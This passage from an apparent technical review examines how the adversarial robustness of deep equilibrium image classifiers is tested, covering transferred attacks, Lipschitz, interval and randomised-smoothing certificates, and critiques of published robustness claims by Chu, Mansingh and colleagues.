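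Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) list seven Square results, from 66.65% to 67.28%, for different starting states and numbers of unrolled steps. Those settings define a gradient, which Square does not use. The small differences may come from Square's random search, or Square may have queried the unrolled states instead of the deployed output. If it queried the unrolled states, the results are weaker evidence about the deployed model.

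### Transferred attacks

In a transferred attack, the tester crafts adversarial images on one model and tries them on another. This can help with the toy layer f(z; x) = 1.5z + x, whose implicit gradient has the wrong sign under plain iteration. A second model with f(z; x) = 0.5z + x has a correct implicit derivative of 2, so an attack built on it raises x, which also raises the first model's output.

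If a transferred attack lowers accuracy more than the attack built for the model, the latter has missed adversarial examples. This is one case of black-box attacks beating white-box ones, which is a warning sign.

Yang, Li and colleagues transferred attacks among their four TRADES-trained defences. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy under any of the 144 intermediate-state attacks built for the model named at the top:

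| Model under test | Built for baseline (%) | Built for adjusted input (%) | Built for random-state loss (%) | Built for both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.46 | 50.73 | 56.66 | 57.37 |
| Adjusted input | 51.58 | 51.41 | 55.60 | 56.09 |
| Loss at random states | 60.00 | 60.24 | 51.10 | 52.89 |
| Both | 59.87 | 60.06 | 55.19 | 55.18 |

Every model is most vulnerable to the attack built for it, so the table shows no sign of obfuscation. But some margins are tiny, such as the one between 55.18% and 55.19% in the bottom row, which is a single image.

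The near-ties occur because the four defences use only two sets of weights. Adjusting the input happens only at test time and leaves the weights unchanged. Attacks transfer almost perfectly between models that share weights, with one exception, a gap of 1.8 points. Attacks built on the other set of weights leave a model's accuracy four to nine points higher than attacks built on the model itself.

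The single-image difference is also a reason for caution. Adjusting the input raised accuracy from 51.10% to 55.19% on attacks that ignored the adjustment. An attack built for the adjusted model should reduce that gain, but it did so by only one image. Either the adjustment helps, or the attack was barely adapted to it, since its gradient does not pass through the adjustment. Under AutoAttack the benefit falls from 4.1 points to 1.9, which gives some support to the second explanation.

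All four models also share an architecture, a solver and a way of approximating the gradient. If unrolling fails in the same way on each of them, transferring attacks among them will not show it. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 would be a more independent source of attacks, since ordinary backpropagation gives its exact gradient. A reversible DEQ would also be more independent, and its design is closer to that of the model under test. Even then, a failed transfer is only weak evidence of robustness, because adversarial images are often less effective on a model they were not made for.

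A different way of estimating the gradient can also find adversarial examples that the usual one misses. Yang, Pang and Liu tried the adjoint Broyden method, which was weaker than unrolling in most of their tests. But against the early exit of DEQ-Large, the attack using its final-state gradient reduced accuracy to 45.29%, compared with 51.90% for the unrolled final-state gradient. At least 661 images therefore withstood the unrolled attack but not the adjoint Broyden attack.

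### Certificates

A certificate proves, without using attack gradients, that no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's prediction on a particular image. The share of test images that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy.

#### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the output can move when the input moves. By the earlier bound for a contraction with factor ρ, changing the image by δ moves the fixed point by at most M‖δ‖/(1 − ρ), where M limits the layer's direct response to the image. Suppose the classifier head is linear. Let m be the true class's lead over a rival class and w the difference between their weight vectors. The rival cannot overtake as long as

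‖δ‖ < m(1 − ρ) / (‖w‖M).

With m = 2 and ‖w‖ = M = 1, the certified radius is 1 for ρ = 0.5 but only 0.2 for ρ = 0.9. The bound has to hold for every input, so it is often far too conservative for a typical image.

The certificate also applies to the fixed point, while the deployed model predicts from the solver's output. If the solver stops within a distance e of the fixed point on both clean and attacked images, the tester has to replace the margin m with m − 2‖w‖e. Without a bound on e, the certificate does not cover the deployed model.

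#### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every class score when each of the image's values can vary by ε. It certifies the image if the true class's lower limit exceeds the upper limit of every other class. In a DEQ, the limits themselves must solve a fixed-point equation.

The ranges can be much too wide. For f(z; x) = −0.5z + x, the true fixed point is x/1.5, which varies over a range of 1.33ε. The interval equations are

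upper = −0.5 · lower + x + ε and lower = −0.5 · upper + x − ε,

which give a range of 4ε, three times too wide. The method treats the state on the two sides of the equation as if it could take different values. With −1.1 in place of −0.5, the interval equations have no valid solution at all, although the fixed point exists.

Interval methods therefore need a more restricted layer. Sato and Iiduka describe one such layer, Wei and Kolter's IBP-MonDEQ, which keeps the unique fixed point of a monotone DEQ and adds an interval guarantee. Sato and Iiduka also list certificates based on Lipschitz constants, semialgebraic descriptions of the layer and mixed monotone systems. Most of this work covers special kinds of DEQ rather than the general DEQs that Yang, Pang and Liu attacked.

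#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability at least p under the noise, the prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

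The proof treats the DEQ as a black box. It assumes only that the solver settings stay the same, not that the solver converged. A poorly converged model can therefore have a valid certificate, though its certified accuracy will probably be low.

Smoothing a DEQ takes a lot of computation because a typical certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies of an image, and each copy needs its own forward solve. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* reduces this computation. Noisy copies of one image have similar fixed points, so the method starts each solve from the fixed point of an earlier copy instead of from zero. After a longer solve for the first batch, each later solve needs only one to three iterations.

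Reusing fixed points breaks the original proof, which needs independent predictions. In the extreme case of a solver that does nothing, every copy would simply inherit the first prediction, and 10,000 identical votes would look like overwhelming evidence. The method corrects for this as follows:

1. It sets aside a small random sample of the noisy copies and classifies them again with the standard solver, starting from zero.
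2. From these it calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of votes for the winning class that the standard solver would not have given.
3. It removes that share from the winning class's votes and calculates p and R from the rest.

For example, if 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for the winning class and the limit is 5%, only 8,550 votes count. With σ = 0.5, this reduces the certified radius from about 0.61 to 0.50. The certificate then applies to the smoothed classifier with the standard solver.

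For a large multiscale DEQ on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the certified accuracies at different radii were:

| Solver | Radius 0 (%) | 0.25 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 1.0 (%) | 1.5 (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 iteration | 28 | 19 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Standard, 30 iterations | 67 | 55 | 45 | 23 | 12 | 12.89 |
| Serialized, 1 iteration | 63 | 53 | 45 | 22 | 12 | 1.79 |
| Serialized, 3 iterations | 66 | 54 | 45 | 23 | 11 | 2.55 |

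Serialized smoothing with three iterations loses at most one percentage point of certified accuracy compared with standard smoothing and takes a fifth of the time. On ImageNet, with σ = 1, both methods certified 39% of images at radius 0.5 and 33% at radius 1, but serialized smoothing took 27 seconds per image and standard smoothing took 88.

A certified accuracy of zero can reflect a limit of the certification method rather than a fragile model. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the method cannot certify a radius above about 3.2σ, or 0.38 when σ = 0.12. So at that σ, the same large DEQ had 69% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but 0% at radius 0.5.

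Smoothing gave higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz bounds in the published comparison. At radius 36/255, certified accuracy was 36% for a Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network, 56% for a stronger Lipschitz method, and 62% for serialized smoothing. The smoothing figure is not fully comparable with the other two, however, because only the Lipschitz certificates are deterministic.

#### What lies between a certificate and an attack

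The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack. For the smoothed DEQ at radius 0.5, the lower bound is 45%. Without attack results, the best upper bound is its accuracy on clean images, roughly 66%, which leaves a range of 21 points. At radius 1 the range is about 43 points. Attacking the smoothed classifier could lower the upper bound at both radii. Yang, Pang and Liu's DEQ-Large has no certificate, so the robust accuracy of its final-state prediction could be anything from 0% to 37.27%.

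The 45% certificate and DEQ-Large's 47.12% under attack come from different classifiers, so they can't be combined to place the true value within a range of about two points. The certified model votes over thousands of noisy copies of each image, and it was trained with Gaussian noise instead of adversarial images.

The norms differ too. The certificate limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while the attack may change every colour value by up to 8/255. Over 3,072 values, such a perturbation can have a length of

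(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74,

far beyond the certified radius of 0.5. In the other direction, a Euclidean radius of 0.25 guarantees safety only against changes of about 1.15/255 per colour value.

Matching the norm and the radius is still not enough if the models differ. Gurumurthy and colleagues' strongest attack at a Euclidean limit of 0.5 left a PGD-trained DEQ with 50.14% accuracy. That model, too, differs from the certified one, so its true robust accuracy could be below 45%.

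### Reading a claim: Lyapunov-stable DEQs

Chu and colleagues report that their stability module keeps a DEQ at about 46% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. They call the stability provable, but the proof is not a robustness certificate because it gives no radius within which the prediction is safe. Lyapunov stability limits the effect of disturbances to the state, not of changes to the image. The image also passes through an ordinary ResNet20 before the equilibrium layer, and the stability condition does not limit how much an attacker can change the ResNet20's output.

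The evidence for robustness is therefore entirely empirical. Chu and colleagues used PGD and iterative FGSM, with two steps at 2/255 and ten at 8/255. They do not state which gradient the attacks took through the equilibrium layer or how many iterations the solver ran, and they did not vary the number of solver iterations. They report no results for Square, AutoAttack or transferred attacks.

The results for their control models suggest that the attacks were weak. Three ordinary convolutional networks, apparently trained without adversarial training, kept between 35% and 37% accuracy under the same PGD attack at 8/255. A full-strength attack should reduce the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero, as PGD-10 did with Yang, Pang and Liu's undefended DEQ.

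The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are stranger. An ordinary DEQ's accuracy fell from 96.99% to 45.98% at 2/255, after only two attack steps, and then only to 45.23% at 8/255. The plateau that the stability module produced on CIFAR-10 therefore also appears here without the module. A fault in the test code could be the cause, such as scaling attacked images differently from clean ones. Running the attack code with a perturbation limit of zero would test for such a fault, since the accuracy should then equal the clean accuracy.

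The version trained with TRADES shows another warning sign. At 8/255, it kept 72.42% accuracy under iterative FGSM but 48.33% under PGD. According to the paper, the main difference between the attacks is that PGD starts from a random point near the image. The 24-point gap suggests that the gradient at the clean image was nearly useless. If so, even the lower figure needs confirmation.

Chu and colleagues also ran the attacks at perturbation sizes up to 20/255 and read the model's insensitivity to the size as a strength. Given the other signs, it is at least as likely that the attacks were failing. The most useful next test would be to run the Square attack on the deployed prediction, followed by a test with adversarial images transferred from an adversarially trained network.

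### Reading a claim: equilibrium propagation

Mansingh and colleagues make a similar claim about classifiers trained by equilibrium propagation, reporting that they are much more robust than ordinary networks, without adversarial training or a loss of clean accuracy. Their checks are considerably better, and include PGD, AutoAttack, Square on 600 images, and the C&W attack, which looks for a small perturbation without a fixed limit on its size. They describe the gradients as exact, because the network is differentiable.

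They also varied the number of settling steps. The levelling-off of PGD described earlier is what one would expect if the gradient converges, but their mathematical argument for it is incomplete. It shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction stops changing, but does not show the same for the derivative of the prediction with respect to the image.

At 8/255, they report these accuracies:

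| Network | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10, Square (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 15 | 47 | 6 | 24 |
| Adversarial training (l2 limit of 1) | 36 | 55 | 26 | 38 |

Square is much weaker than AutoAttack on the equilibrium-propagation network, so there is no sign that the network's gradients are obfuscated. But the CIFAR-10 figure of 15% may be a copying error, because the network's four AutoAttack accuracies, at limits from 1/255 to 8/255, are identical to its four accuracies under PGD with a Euclidean limit. The 44% listed at 5/255 would also put the network ahead of one of the adversarially trained networks, although according to the text those networks did better under AutoAttack.

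The CIFAR-100 figures do not have this problem, and they weaken the claim. At 8/255 the network is no more robust than the ordinary one (6% against 7%). It does better at smaller perturbations, such as 1/255 (51% against 38%). Mansingh and colleagues average over all attacks and perturbation sizes, which gives 44% against 33% and obscures this difference. An attacker would choose the strongest attack, so the relevant figure is the minimum at each size.

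Under the C&W attack, the network kept 29% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 2% for the ordinary one, at the largest setting of the constant that favours misclassification over a small perturbation. An attack with no size limit should eventually fool any classifier on every image, so the constant may have been too small. Raising it until accuracy reaches zero would show whether it was. Mansingh and colleagues also kept PGD at 20 steps and report no transferred attacks, so a stronger attack might still lower accuracy at small perturbations, where the claimed advantage lies.
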